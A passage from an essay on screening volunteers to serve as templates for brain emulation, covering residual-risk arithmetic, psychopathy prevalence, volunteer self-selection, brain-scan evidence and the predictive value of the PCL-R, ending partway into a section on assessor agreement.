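With the strict cut-off, about 200 loyal employees fall under suspicion for every spy caught. Many of them have skills that took years to acquire, and the agency must either investigate them all or lose them. The Central Intelligence Agency once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were effectively suspended for years. The committee concluded that polygraphs are not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. The Department of Energy later limited most testing to cases with a specific cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department said this cut the number of employees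 covered from over 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

The strict cut-off looks attractive for an emulation project. A project that needs ten templates and has 10,000 volunteers can reject 1,600 harmless people, or even 9,000, and still have enough left. A volunteer who fails goes back to ordinary life, whereas a parole board that wrongly refuses a prisoner may keep a harmless person locked up for years, and an employer that wrongly rejects an applicant loses a worker it may need. The National Research Council says more generally that a suspicious cut-off is sensible when false alarms do little harm, and that a miss is worse the more damage the person could do. Feygin and colleagues seem to share this view, since they would exclude anyone who deviates significantly from normal behavior.

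The lenient cut-off is more dangerous than its accuracy suggests. It classifies over 99.5% of people correctly, but the share of spies only falls from 0.1% of those tested to 0.08% of those who pass. The committee met officials in several agencies who regarded anyone who passed a polygraph as cleared. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, it tested about 700 people, and its director said that fewer than 1% had unresolved results. The committee thought that Hanssen could easily have passed a series of such tests. An emulation project might make the same mistake if it adjusted its cut-off until its founder and main funders passed.

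One argument for making the cut-off as strict as possible is that it lowers the residual risk. Suppose the operator of the 80% test moves the cut-off until only 5% of harmless candidates pass. If the scores follow bell curves, almost no dangerous candidates get through, and the residual risk falls to about 0.009%.

But suppose that five of the 100 dangerous applicants know exactly what the test rewards and get nearly perfect scores. At the original cut-off, the test would miss these five and 19 others, so the residual risk would be about 0.3%. At the strict cut-off, the five would still pass, along with only 495 harmless people, so the residual risk would be 1%, the same as before the test. A stricter cut-off protects against random errors, but it can backfire when some people are very good at faking the desired answers. The National Research Council also warns that people have more reason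 to try to beat a test when the stakes are higher, and few stakes would be higher than the chance to be copied a million times. Beyond some point, a project that can afford to turn away more harmless candidates would do better to add different kinds of tests than to make the same test stricter.

If 1% of applicants are dangerous, an ordinary employer who hires one person without screening takes on an expected 0.01 dangerous people. For a million copies of one template to match that figure, the chance that the template is still dangerous after screening would have to be one in 100 million. Each independent 80% test divides the odds by four, so this would take ten tests. About 11% of harmless candidates would pass all ten, which is enough if thousands apply, but nobody has ten tests that fail for unrelated reasons.

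### How common dangerous people are

The 1% base rate used so far is only a round number. Research on psychopathy is the best starting point for a real estimate, because there is more of it than there is on the prevalence of sadism or of dangerous people in general.

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of adults outside prisons and clinics, covering 11,497 people in 16 samples. The pooled data gave an estimated psychopathy rate of 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%. Rates in the individual samples varied widely, from 0% to 21%.

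Part of the disagreement is about what counts as psychopathy. Studies that used the PCL-R or its short version gave a pooled estimate of 1.2% (interval 0% to 3.7%), while studies that used other methods gave 5.4%. Some of those other methods used a low threshold. Two studies of students counted anyone who scored at least 3 on half of 16 questionnaire items as psychopathic.

The lower figure, 1.2%, isn't necessarily the better one for this purpose, because the PCL-R could miss many of the people who would most worry an emulation project. The PCL-R is a 40-point scale with a usual cut-off of 30, and its developers validated it on prisoners. It has items on juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes. A callous person who has never been caught gets few or no points on these items and may fall below the cut-off. Questionnaires, by contrast, wrongly count some people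 who are merely blunt about being selfish, though they also miss people who lie.

The estimates also vary with the kind of people studied. Sanz-García and colleagues put the prevalence at 1.9% in community samples, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% in organizations. The last figure comes from three studies of managers, purchasing professionals and advertising staff, with a total of 668 people, and its interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. In the six studies that allowed a comparison of the sexes, the estimates were 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women. People who apply to become the first template may well resemble ambitious professionals more than they resemble the general public, but the evidence is too limited to justify using the 12.9% figure.

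The prevalence of psychopathy is also only a proxy for b. It leaves out sadists and violent people who are not psychopaths, and it includes people who score high on psychopathy but would never do serious harm, so b could be higher or lower. For a screen meant to catch only extreme cases, b could be well under 1%.

### Who would volunteer

Volunteers are not a random sample, and several writers on AI risk have worried that uploading would appeal especially to selfish or callous people. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea in *The dark path to eternal life*, using 1,007 native English speakers recruited online. Participants filled in a short questionnaire on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, then read a story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain to a computer. His body collapses,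 and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants then answered nine questions about whether he had acted rightly.

Approval of uploading had a correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism and 0.15 with psychopathy, and practically none with narcissism. Before collecting data, Laakasuo and colleagues had predicted that psychopathy would be linked to approval even after accounting for disgust sensitivity and utilitarian moral views. They found only a weak link, which disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism, which predicted approval better. They suggest that psychopathy involves a need for immediate rewards, whereas uploading would appeal to someone with long-term plans. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

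A correlation of 0.18 is small, but it could matter at the extremes. Suppose both traits follow bell curves and only the 10% of people who most approve of uploading volunteer. Then about 2% of volunteers would come from the most Machiavellian 1% of the population. If those were the dangerous people, b would double, and the residual risk after one 80% test would be about 0.5%.

That calculation uses approval of what someone else did to estimate who would apply, but the people who approve and the people who would apply may differ a lot. The participants were also ordinary members of the public. Laakasuo stressed in an interview for *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (Dolan, 2021) that the study was not about people who identify as transhumanists (supporters of using technology to transcend human limits). Transhumanists would probably be among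 the first to volunteer.

Another study found no such link. Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer (2022), in *Human enhancement and personality*, asked 199 people, most of them university students, to write down what would happen if people could upload their brains and become immortal. Independent raters judged how positive each answer was. These ratings correlated at 0.01 with Machiavellianism and 0.04 with psychopathy. But people can imagine good consequences without approving of uploading, and with 199 people the margin of error is about 0.14 either way, so the study could have missed a weak link.

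There are also innocent reasons to approve of uploading. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) drew on the same 1,007 people, so it is not an independent check on the Machiavellianism result. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.6 among people who were sure there is no afterlife and 3.9 among those who believed in one. People who felt that their lives mattered less also approved more, a correlation about as strong as the one with Machiavellianism. A pool of volunteers might therefore contain more people who expect no afterlife, more who feel insignificant, and perhaps a few more manipulators.

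A study about prisons gives better evidence on actual volunteering. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, psychologists randomly assigned male students to act as guards or prisoners, and stopped after six days because some guards had become cruel. The psychologists blamed the situation. Carnahan and McFarland asked whether the advertisement for volunteers might have attracted unusual people (*Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, 2007; titled *Let's Go Directly to Jail!* in manuscript). They placed nearly the same advertisement in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering men $70 a day to take part in "a psychological study of prison life", along with other advertisements that left out the words "of prison life".

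They excluded 48 applicants who reported such things as mental health problems, a criminal record, repeated fighting or theft, or a family history of crime or mental illness. This left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other. Going by the published test statistics, the prison volunteers scored roughly 0.9 standard deviations higher on aggression, about 0.7 higher on narcissism and on social dominance (support for some groups ruling over others), and nearly 0.6 higher on Machiavellianism. They scored about 0.4 lower on empathy and altruism.

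These effects are much larger than a correlation of 0.18, and they appeared among people who had already passed a rough background check based on their own answers. An emulation project that first rejected people with bad records could still be left with an unusually aggressive pool of candidates.

But the sample was small, and the prison volunteers were not extreme, averaging near the midpoint on most scales. A statistical model using all seven traits correctly classified 80% of the volunteers by the study they had applied for, but only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers. Always guessing the ordinary study would have been right 67% of the time. The prison volunteers might also have tried to look tough to get in. To check this, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to answer as if applying to one study or the other, and found no difference between the two groups on any trait.

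The study also doesn't show that such volunteers would have been crueler as guards, because nobody ran the prison. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel argue in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* that people in such roles are unlikely to turn cruel unless leaders persuade them that cruelty serves a noble cause. The original experimenters also criticized the volunteer study, and McFarland and Carnahan replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009) that personality affects both who applies and whom others select. This would also be true of an emulation project, where a charming candidate can win over the people who choose.

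The closest thing to a replication is *Recruitment strategies bias sampling and shape replicability* (Vaughan-Johnston, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024), which reports three experiments with 1,009 North American students. In the first, students rated descriptions of invented studies that mentioned money, quick course credit, fun or an interesting topic, and students with different motives preferred different descriptions. In the other two, the wording also changed who turned up. These experiments support the idea that advertisements select for personality, but they measured interest in rewards and enjoyment rather than cruelty, and did not use the prison advertisement.

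Nobody has advertised for templates, so we don't know how much the applicants would differ from the public. An advertisement offering the chance to live forever and run a thousand companies at once would probably attract different people from one describing years of tests and a job under close supervision. If b were 5%, the residual risk after one 80% test would be about 1.3%. With ten templates, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 12%. A second, fully independent test would reduce the risk for each template to about 0.3%, roughly the same as after a single test when b is 1%.

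A project could also try to lower b before testing anyone by picking people at random from a population register, as courts do for jurors, and asking whether they would be willing to be copied. Those who agreed would still be volunteers in a sense, but the project would no longer depend on people who had sought out the chance.

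## Evidence from brain scans

Brain measures appeal to screeners mainly because they might be hard to fake. Even a candidate who can charm an interviewer cannot change the size of a brain region to pass the screening. An emulation project would also have unusually good images of each candidate's brain, because emulation requires them. If callousness or cruelty were recognizable in those images, screeners could look for these traits without trusting anything the candidate said.

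For more than two decades, researchers have searched brain scans, mostly of imprisoned men, for signs of a dangerous disposition. They have found some average differences between groups, but most are small, many of the findings contradict each other, and none comes close to showing whether a particular person is dangerous.

### How the studies work

Almost all of this research uses MRI. A structural scan takes a still picture of the brain, and software measures the volume, thickness or surface area of the gray matter in each region. A functional scan tracks blood oxygen levels, which change with neural activity, while the person does a task. Researchers usually subtract the activity in one condition from the activity in another. For example, they may subtract a person's brain activity while looking at neutral faces from their activity while looking at fearful ones.

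Researchers then relate the scan results to psychopathy in one of two ways. Some compare people with high and low PCL-R scores, typically 30 or more against 20 or less, and leave out everyone in between. Others look for a correlation across the whole sample. Either way, a single study can involve dozens of tests, because there are many brain regions and several ways to measure each, so some tests will look positive by chance.

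Theories of psychopathy suggest which brain regions to examine. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, helps people learn what to fear. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, helps them weigh good and bad outcomes. The psychologist James Blair proposed that when these regions work poorly, a person fails to connect harmful acts with their unpleasant results. The neuroscientist Kent Kiehl's theory covers a wider ring of regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in noticing errors and responding to pain. Other researchers have looked at the striatum, which responds to rewards, to explain why psychopaths seek thrills.

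Some support for these theories comes from brain injuries. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, survived an accident that severely damaged his frontal lobe, and according to some reports he became disrespectful and irresponsible. Neurologists later described similar patients as having "acquired sociopathy". But Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, note that such patients rarely have the full set of psychopathic traits.

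### Contradictory findings

Two meta-analyses of the functional studies reached opposite conclusions about the amygdala. *A view behind the mask of sanity* (Poeppl et al., 2018) combined 753 reported peaks of activity from 28 studies and found that psychopathy was associated with lower activity in the right amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) combined 460 peaks from 25 studies and found higher activity in the right amygdala. It replicated none of the earlier findings, and its result for the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was also the opposite of the earlier one.

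Poeppl and colleagues counted individual peaks, so a few studies that reported many peaks could have had a large influence. Deming and Koenigs counted each comparison once and gave larger studies more weight. However, they had to leave out 68 studies that had examined only regions chosen in advance, and such studies had supplied much of the evidence for an underactive amygdala. It is hard to say which result is closer to the truth, and a screener could not use the amygdala without knowing whether high or low activity indicates a dangerous disposition.

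Deming, Griffiths and colleagues then counted every test that researchers had reported for the middle of the frontal lobe. They found 1,573 tests in 101 studies, and 85.4% of the tests showed no statistically significant link with psychopathy. The significant results did not cluster in one place, and many of the peaks lay mostly outside the region that the original researchers had named.

A null result does not prove that there is no difference. The functional studies of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had 63 participants on average, and a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about a third of the time. The larger studies found more differences. If these reflected a real difference that small studies had missed, most of them should be in the same direction, but they aren't. Among the largest studies of activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, 30% found higher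 activity in more psychopathic people and 25% found lower activity.

Nearly 15% of the tests produced significant results, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance if there were nothing to find and researchers reported every test. Real differences could explain the excess, but so could selective publication or the effects of drug use.

### How reviews made the evidence look stronger

Null results are much less common in reviews of this research than in the studies themselves. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, collected 38 structural MRI studies that used the PCL-R or its short version. Of the 791 results in these studies, 64% were null. The team also checked 45 reviews of the same research, which listed 1,001 results, counting repeats, and only 9% of those were null.

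Reviewers might have had a good reason for reporting so few null results if they had concentrated on the most important brain regions and skipped the rest. To test this, Jalava and colleagues looked at the amygdala separately. Six of the 13 amygdala results in the original studies were null (46%), compared with three of the 116 in the reviews (about 3%). Reviews based on a systematic search of the literature were no more accurate than the others.

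Lawyers and forensic psychologists rely on reviews. All 15 reviews that made recommendations for courts or prisons concluded that psychopathy has a basis in the brain. An emulation project that asked an expert to summarize the field might well get the same answer. It would do better to ask for a full list of the tests in each study, including those that found nothing.

### Whether there is a signature

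The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who worked on both counts of null results, argues in Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths* that no reliable evidence links psychopathy, as the PCL-R measures it, to any brain abnormality. He thinks drug misuse, medication or head injuries might better explain the few significant findings. He also suspects that scientists exaggerate because exciting results help their careers, though he concedes that reviewers may have omitted the null results by mistake.

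Others still believe that psychopathy has a signature in the brain. Kiehl wrote in a 2014 book that the consistency of psychopaths' brain abnormalities never ceased to amaze him. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, a 2025 review, reports that six of seven functional studies of emotional faces found reduced activity in psychopathic people. This seems to conflict with the frontal lobe counts because the two reviews count differently. A study can be one of the six if it found reduced activity in any part of the brain, even if most of its tests were null. That makes the agreement look much stronger than it is, since a screener would need the same region to be less active each time.

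The list of suspect regions has also grown long. *Evil's Anatomy*, a review from January 2026, names more than a dozen in which violent people tend to have less gray matter. It lists smaller temporal lobes as a common finding, but cites a study that found more gray matter there in 11-year-old boys. With so many regions, an examiner could probably find something suspicious in almost any brain.

The signature might still lie in a network of connected regions. In *Mapping the psychopathic brain*, Dugré and De Brito (2025) pooled comparisons of 609 psychopathic people with 699 controls from 27 samples, as well as correlations from 19 samples with 1,689 people. They found no single region where the results converged. They then used a standard map of which regions tend to be active together in healthy people to look up the connections of each reported location, and found that the scattered locations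 shared a network. *Mapping the Structural Brain Network of Psychopathy*, a 2025 preprint, applies a similar approach to brain structure, after an ordinary meta-analysis of 20 samples had found only weak agreement about location.

In January 2026 neuroscientists in Amsterdam and Queensland published a serious objection to a closely related method, lesion network mapping, which starts from the locations of brain damage. They examined more than 200 studies and found that the method gives nearly the same network whatever the disorder, because every study uses the same standard map of connections. According to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), even randomly generated locations produce the same general pattern. In the railway comparison, most stations are well connected to the main line, so the method would pick out the main line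 whichever stations had delays.

Defenders of the method disagree. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that the psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi and the neurologist Michael Fox reanalyzed their own data and found networks specific to each condition. They say that researchers can remove the shared pattern by testing each map against maps for other conditions. Martijn van den Heuvel, who led the critical study, doubts that such tests solve the problem. The dispute is about lesion studies, and it is unclear how far the criticism applies to psychopathy. Still, the dispute is a good reason not to treat the shared network as established.

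Even if the network is real, it would be of limited use for screening. Dugré and De Brito mapped its connections in healthy people, so an examiner could use their map as a guide to where to look, but not to learn how a dangerous candidate's network would differ from anyone else's.

### Two recent structural studies

Two recent studies of brain structure show little agreement even about which side of psychopathy is visible in scans. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2025) studied 39 men with psychopathic traits. *New neuroscience research links psychopathy's antisocial features to distinct brain structure abnormalities* (Dolan, 2025) reports that their impulsive and antisocial behavior went with smaller volumes in a number of brain regions. In a sample of 39, a correlation must exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so the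 significant correlations are likely to be overestimates. Even a reliable marker of such behavior would add little for an emulation project, which could usually learn about the behavior from a candidate's record.

The other study is much larger and linked brain structure mainly to callous traits. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) scanned prisoners in a mobile MRI unit on prison grounds and analyzed 804 of them. They divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into 360 regions. Men with higher scores for interpersonal and affective traits, which include callousness, had a larger surface area in 103 of these regions, compared with only three for lifestyle and antisocial traits.

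This is probably the best evidence so far that callousness is linked to visible differences in the brain. The sample is far larger than usual, and the team tested its predictions on men whose data it had not used to build the model. Among those men, surface area explained about 8% of the variation in interpersonal and affective traits (95% confidence interval 2% to 13%), and thickness explained about 6%. Neither predicted the lifestyle and antisocial traits, or how much empathy the men said they had.

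But Radecki and colleagues had expected the opposite, that psychopathic men would have less gray matter, as most earlier studies had found. Other researchers have also reported smaller surface areas in antisocial people. The study is the strongest recent support for a signature, but it conflicts with the usual description of that signature, and Kiehl, a leading advocate of the idea, is a co-author. Another team needs to repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

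### From a group difference to one candidate

Radecki and colleagues compared 178 prisoners who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R with 289 who scored 20 or less. The high scorers had a larger total cortical surface area, by 0.39 standard deviations after adjustment for age, IQ and head size. Even if this finding is correct, it is of little use in judging any one man.

If surface area follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the two curves overlap by about 85%, and about 35% of the men with low psychopathy scores have a larger surface area than the average man with a high score. An examiner who put the cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify 58% of each group correctly, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

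Suppose a project used this cut-off on 10,000 candidates, 1% of them dangerous, and the difference between dangerous and harmless candidates were as large as the one between these prisoners. The test would catch 58 of the 100 dangerous people and miss 42. It would pass 5,712 of the 9,900 harmless people and reject the other 4,188. The share of dangerous people would fall from 1% of all candidates to about 0.73% of those who passed. The real result would probably be worse, because the study left 337 men with middling scores out of the comparison, and a project would have to judge such people too.

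A model that combines many regions should do better than total surface area alone. Explaining 8% of the variation means that the model's predictions correlate with the rated traits at about 0.28. If this held among volunteers, and both the predictions and the traits followed bell curves, the model would separate the most callous 1% from everyone else with an AUC of about 0.71. That would cut a base rate of 1% to a residual risk of a little over 0.5%. The confidence interval corresponds to an AUC between about 0.61 and 0.76.

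Halving the risk would be worthwhile, especially with a measure whose errors depend little on how well a candidate lies. But this estimate is optimistic. Callousness probably varies less among ordinary volunteers than among prisoners, which would weaken the correlation. The calculation also equates a high callousness rating with being dangerous.

Some researchers have skipped personality ratings and tried to predict what prisoners will do. In a 2013 study of 96 released men, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found that those with low activity in the anterior cingulate during a test of impulse control had roughly double the odds of rearrest within four years.

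### Prisoners, drugs and head injuries

Deming, Griffiths and colleagues found that nearly every study that used the PCL-R recruited people from prisons, jails or forensic hospitals. Recruiting in prisons is convenient because they hold many psychopaths and keep files on them, but it means that researchers have mostly scanned people who were caught. About 90% of the men in Radecki and colleagues' sample reported having committed a violent crime. An emulation project would reject such people before scanning them.

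Prisoners' lives also affect their brains. An impulsive man is more likely to drink heavily, take drugs, crash a car and get hit on the head. If his frontal lobe looks unusual at forty, these things may have caused it, and his temperament may have had no visible effect of its own. Comparing psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners helps, since both groups have often lived hard lives, but the psychopathic prisoners' lives may have been harder. In Radecki and colleagues' sample, they had used drugs and alcohol for somewhat longer. Adjusting for this hardly changed the differences in surface area, but the team does not list head injury among its adjustments.

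A scan that detects the effects of drug use or fighting would miss a callous man who has stayed sober, avoided fights and built a career, and he is the kind of candidate most likely to pass the other checks. If heavy drug use changes the brain and dangerous people use more drugs, the scan could still identify some of them, but a hair test would be a much cheaper way to detect drug use.

Scans of people without convictions are therefore more relevant, but there are few of them and their results conflict. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* (Nummenmaa et al., 2021) reports scans of 19 violent offenders, 19 matched controls and 100 well-functioning people with no convictions. Psychopathic offenders had less dense gray matter in the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes) and the anterior insula. Among the unconvicted people, those who reported more callous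 emotional traits had less dense gray matter in the same two areas. Screeners would hope for this pattern because it would mean that findings from prisons also apply to people without convictions.

In *Cortical and subcortical grey matter correlates of psychopathic traits*, by contrast, Chester, Ogawa and colleagues (2023) found that among 97 well-functioning Japanese adults, those who scored higher on interpersonal and affective traits had more gray matter in the anterior cingulate and at the edge of the amygdala. The team suggested that the same regions may matter in people inside and outside prison but that the relationship may be reversed. If so, a test developed on prisoners could reject the wrong volunteers. Both studies also used questionnaires to measure the traits of people outside prison, so a callous participant who denied it would have scored low.

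### James Fallon's scan

The best-known story about a psychopath's brain is that of James Fallon, a neuroscientist whom an emulation project might well have accepted. He wrote in *The Psychopath Inside* (2013) that he discovered by accident, while studying scans of his own brain, that he was a psychopath. Writing in Nautilus, Larsen describes the book as an absorbing but scientifically untenable story.

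Fallon's story is a poor argument for screening people by brain scan. He knew the scan was his when he used it to interpret his life, and most people who looked for signs of coldness in their own past would find some. In a fairer test, researchers would ask examiners to pick out the psychopaths from a set of unlabeled scans, then compare their answers with assessments by people who had not seen the scans.

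Interpreting his scan also requires knowing how many harmless people have similar ones. Suppose, generously, that half of all psychopaths had a certain pattern and only 5% of other people did. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them psychopaths, the pattern would appear in 50 psychopaths and 495 others. Someone with the pattern would have less than a one in ten chance of being a psychopath.

A project with plenty of volunteers could still reject everyone with the pattern and have enough people left. Accepting a psychopath whose scan looked ordinary would be a more serious mistake. Fallon's case gives no indication of how often this would happen, because he wrote about it after finding a surprising scan, and a psychopath with an ordinary scan would have no such discovery to report.

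### Looking for pleasure in other people's pain

Althaus and Baumann hoped for a brain measure of sadism that would detect pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. Sadism might seem easier to find than callousness, which involves a missing response. The closest evidence comes from studies of psychopathy and of ordinary people, which did not select anyone for sadism.

In a 2013 experiment, Decety, Chen and colleagues asked prisoners to imagine someone else in physical pain. In the psychopathic men, activity rose in the ventral striatum, which is active when people expect a reward. The rise was larger in men with higher scores for interpersonal and affective traits. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* proposes that these men may enjoy other people's distress.

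Activity in the striatum doesn't prove that someone is enjoying himself. Porges and Decety (2013), in *Violence as a source of pleasure or displeasure*, scanned 49 men while they watched clips of mixed martial arts fights. The fights activated the striatum and many other areas, but the amount of activity did not depend on whether the men said they liked watching such fights. Men who said they liked them differed from those who didn't in how closely activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. The nucleus accumbens also responds when people expect something unpleasant. And many harmless people enjoy watching trained fighters who have agreed to fight.

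The brain's response to another person's pain also depends on who is suffering. Fox, Sobhani and Aziz-Zadeh (2013), in *Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity*, showed Jewish men videos of people in pain, some of them antisemites and others tolerant and likable. The striatum responded more strongly to the antisemites' pain. A crude test for sadism could therefore flag someone who responds this way only to an enemy's pain. A better test would use videos of strangers who had done nothing wrong, and researchers would compare the candidate's response with those of people whose conduct was already known. For that comparison, they would have to recruit confirmed sadists who agreed to be scanned.

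Activity during a task is also easier to fake than the size of a brain region. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of hands touching or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other men's when they just watched, but fairly normally when they were told to feel what the people in the films felt. A candidate who guessed the purpose of the test could make the same effort without being told, or think about something else while a victim was on the screen. Examiners could make this harder by disguising the test, for example as a memory test, but the disguise would work only until candidates heard about it.

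### What a complete wiring map would add

Callousness may depend on details of the brain's wiring too fine for any MRI scanner to resolve, which could be why the research has been inconclusive. But an emulation project would eventually have an image of every synapse.

Researchers would not know how to recognize a dangerous pattern in such a map, though, because they would first need maps of many brains whose owners' conduct, both good and bad, is known. No such collection exists, since nobody has yet mapped even one whole human brain. The closest research uses MRI to trace large bundles of nerve fibers. *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct brain networks in new neuroscience research* (Dolan, 2025) reports that young adults with more psychopathic traits had distinctive patterns of such connections, but this is again an average difference between groups.

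The collection would have to be large. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues point out that linking personality to ordinary MRI measures may take hundreds or even thousands of people. A wiring map is far more detailed, which can make the problem worse. Researchers comparing trillions of connections across only a few hundred brains could find many differences between kind and cruel people that were due to chance. Different wiring may also produce the same behavior, so two equally callous people might have little wiring in common.

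Mapping 800 brains would cost nearly $7 quadrillion today. At $1 million per brain, it would cost $800 million, which a rich project might pay. The project would also need donors, and only about ten of 800 people picked at random would be psychopaths, based on the PCL-R estimate of 1.2%. Prisoners who had already been assessed could agree to donate their brains after death. This would supply many more psychopaths, but it would bring back the bias toward people who were caught.

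Another difficulty is that the scan destroys the brain, so examiners would see a candidate's map only after the candidate had died. They could still refuse to run the emulation, but a healthy volunteer would then have died for a copy that never existed. The team would also be under great pressure to find nothing wrong with a brain on which it had just spent years and a fortune. It would be more humane to take templates only from people who were already dying, and to tell them beforehand that the project might decide not to run their emulations.

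## Evidence from questionnaires, interviews and laboratory tests

Psychologists can assess a living candidate without a scanner by interviewing them, giving them a questionnaire, or setting up a situation in which they could be cruel. These methods cost much less than brain imaging, and some predict violence moderately well among prisoners. But the candidate supplies much of the evidence, and a volunteer for emulation would probably be intelligent, would badly want to pass, and would know that the project was looking for kind people. Hardly any of the research involved people like that.

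### How the PCL-R works

The PCL-R is the standard measure of psychopathy in prisons and courts. The assessor uses an interview and institutional files to score each of the 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it applies. *Predicting Institutional Violence* (Schmid, García-López et al., 2025) explains that the ratings should reflect the person's whole life. A calm year before the interview should therefore not change them much.

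Assessors who have both an interview and files usually apply a conventional threshold of 30 points out of 40. Researchers who have only the files often use another conventional threshold, about 25, because ratings from files come out slightly low for high scorers, according to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*.

Eighteen of the items belong to one of two factors, which correspond to the two sides of psychopathy. Factor 1 has eight items: superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility. Factor 2 has ten items, five on an erratic lifestyle, such as impulsiveness and living off other people, and five on antisocial behavior, such as poor control of temper and juvenile delinquency. The two remaining items, on promiscuity and short marriages, count only toward the total score.

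The PCL-R relies on files as well as an interview. If a prisoner describes a happy marriage, for example, the assessor can check the police reports. With enough records, an assessor can produce a usable rating of someone who lies throughout the interview or refuses to be interviewed at all.

### What a high score predicts

*Psychopathy and dangerousness* (Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo) pooled ten earlier meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people. Psychopathy, whether rated by a clinician or self-reported, correlated at 0.28 with measures of dangerousness, which included new offenses, violence and self-reported aggression. This correlation is equivalent to a standardized difference of about 0.59. If the cut-off were set to make sensitivity and specificity equal, a test this accurate would correctly classify about 62% of dangerous people and 62% of everyone else. If 1% of candidates were dangerous,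 about 0.63% of those who passed would still be dangerous.

Gillespie and colleagues call the association meaningful in both the short and the long term, but Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* argues that PCL scores are at best moderately related to the outcomes that courts care about, and that researchers may have overstated the link with danger. The two sides roughly agree on the size of the correlation but disagree about how much it matters. Gillespie and colleagues put the correlation for criminal history and other fixed facts about an offender's past at 0.20 to 0.30. A psychopathy score therefore predicts danger about as well as a criminal record does. That accuracy is respectable in a prison, but an emulation project would already have rejected everyone with a serious record.

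Part of the correlation may also be circular. In *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality*, Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013) conclude that psychopathy measures seem to predict physical aggression because they include past physical aggression. People who have hit others tend to do it again, and an assessor can predict this from their history without a theory of psychopathy.

The results for the two factors point the same way. Gillespie and colleagues list these correlations from an earlier meta-analysis of studies that followed offenders over time:

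| Outcome | Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective) | Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial) |
|---|---|---|
| Violence in an institution | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| New violent offense | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Any new offense | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| New sexual offense | 0.05 | 0.08 |

This is a problem for an emulation project, because the most worrying candidates are high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2. Schmid and colleagues found something similar when they followed 114 men in a Mexico City prison for three months. The total score predicted violence, as did the ratings for manipulation and charm, lifestyle, and antisocial behavior, but the ratings that cover callousness and lack of remorse did not. They also describe a study of 153 men released from prison in Argentina, in which the two halves of Factor 1 predicted new violent offenses with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than chance.

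Callousness may do harm even without impulsiveness. These studies mostly count recorded offenses, so they could miss a callous man with good self-control who hurts people in legal ways or avoids getting caught. Schmid and colleagues also cite research in which the interpersonal traits were more closely linked to planned violence, and the lifestyle traits to reactive violence. But the follow-up studies of prisoners offer little direct support for the fear of callous, self-controlled people.

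Other tools for predicting violence are at best moderately accurate. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals and judged 49 of the studies to be at high risk of bias. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUCs of the four tools with enough good data ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. In the nine studies that reported sensitivity and specificity, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 80%. The tool with the highest AUC was a set of ten items about the patient's history, which again would provide little information about a volunteer who has never been in trouble.

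### Whether assessors agree

Two assessors who rate the same person should give similar scores. Researchers measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people assessed. The rest comes from differences between assessors and from chance.

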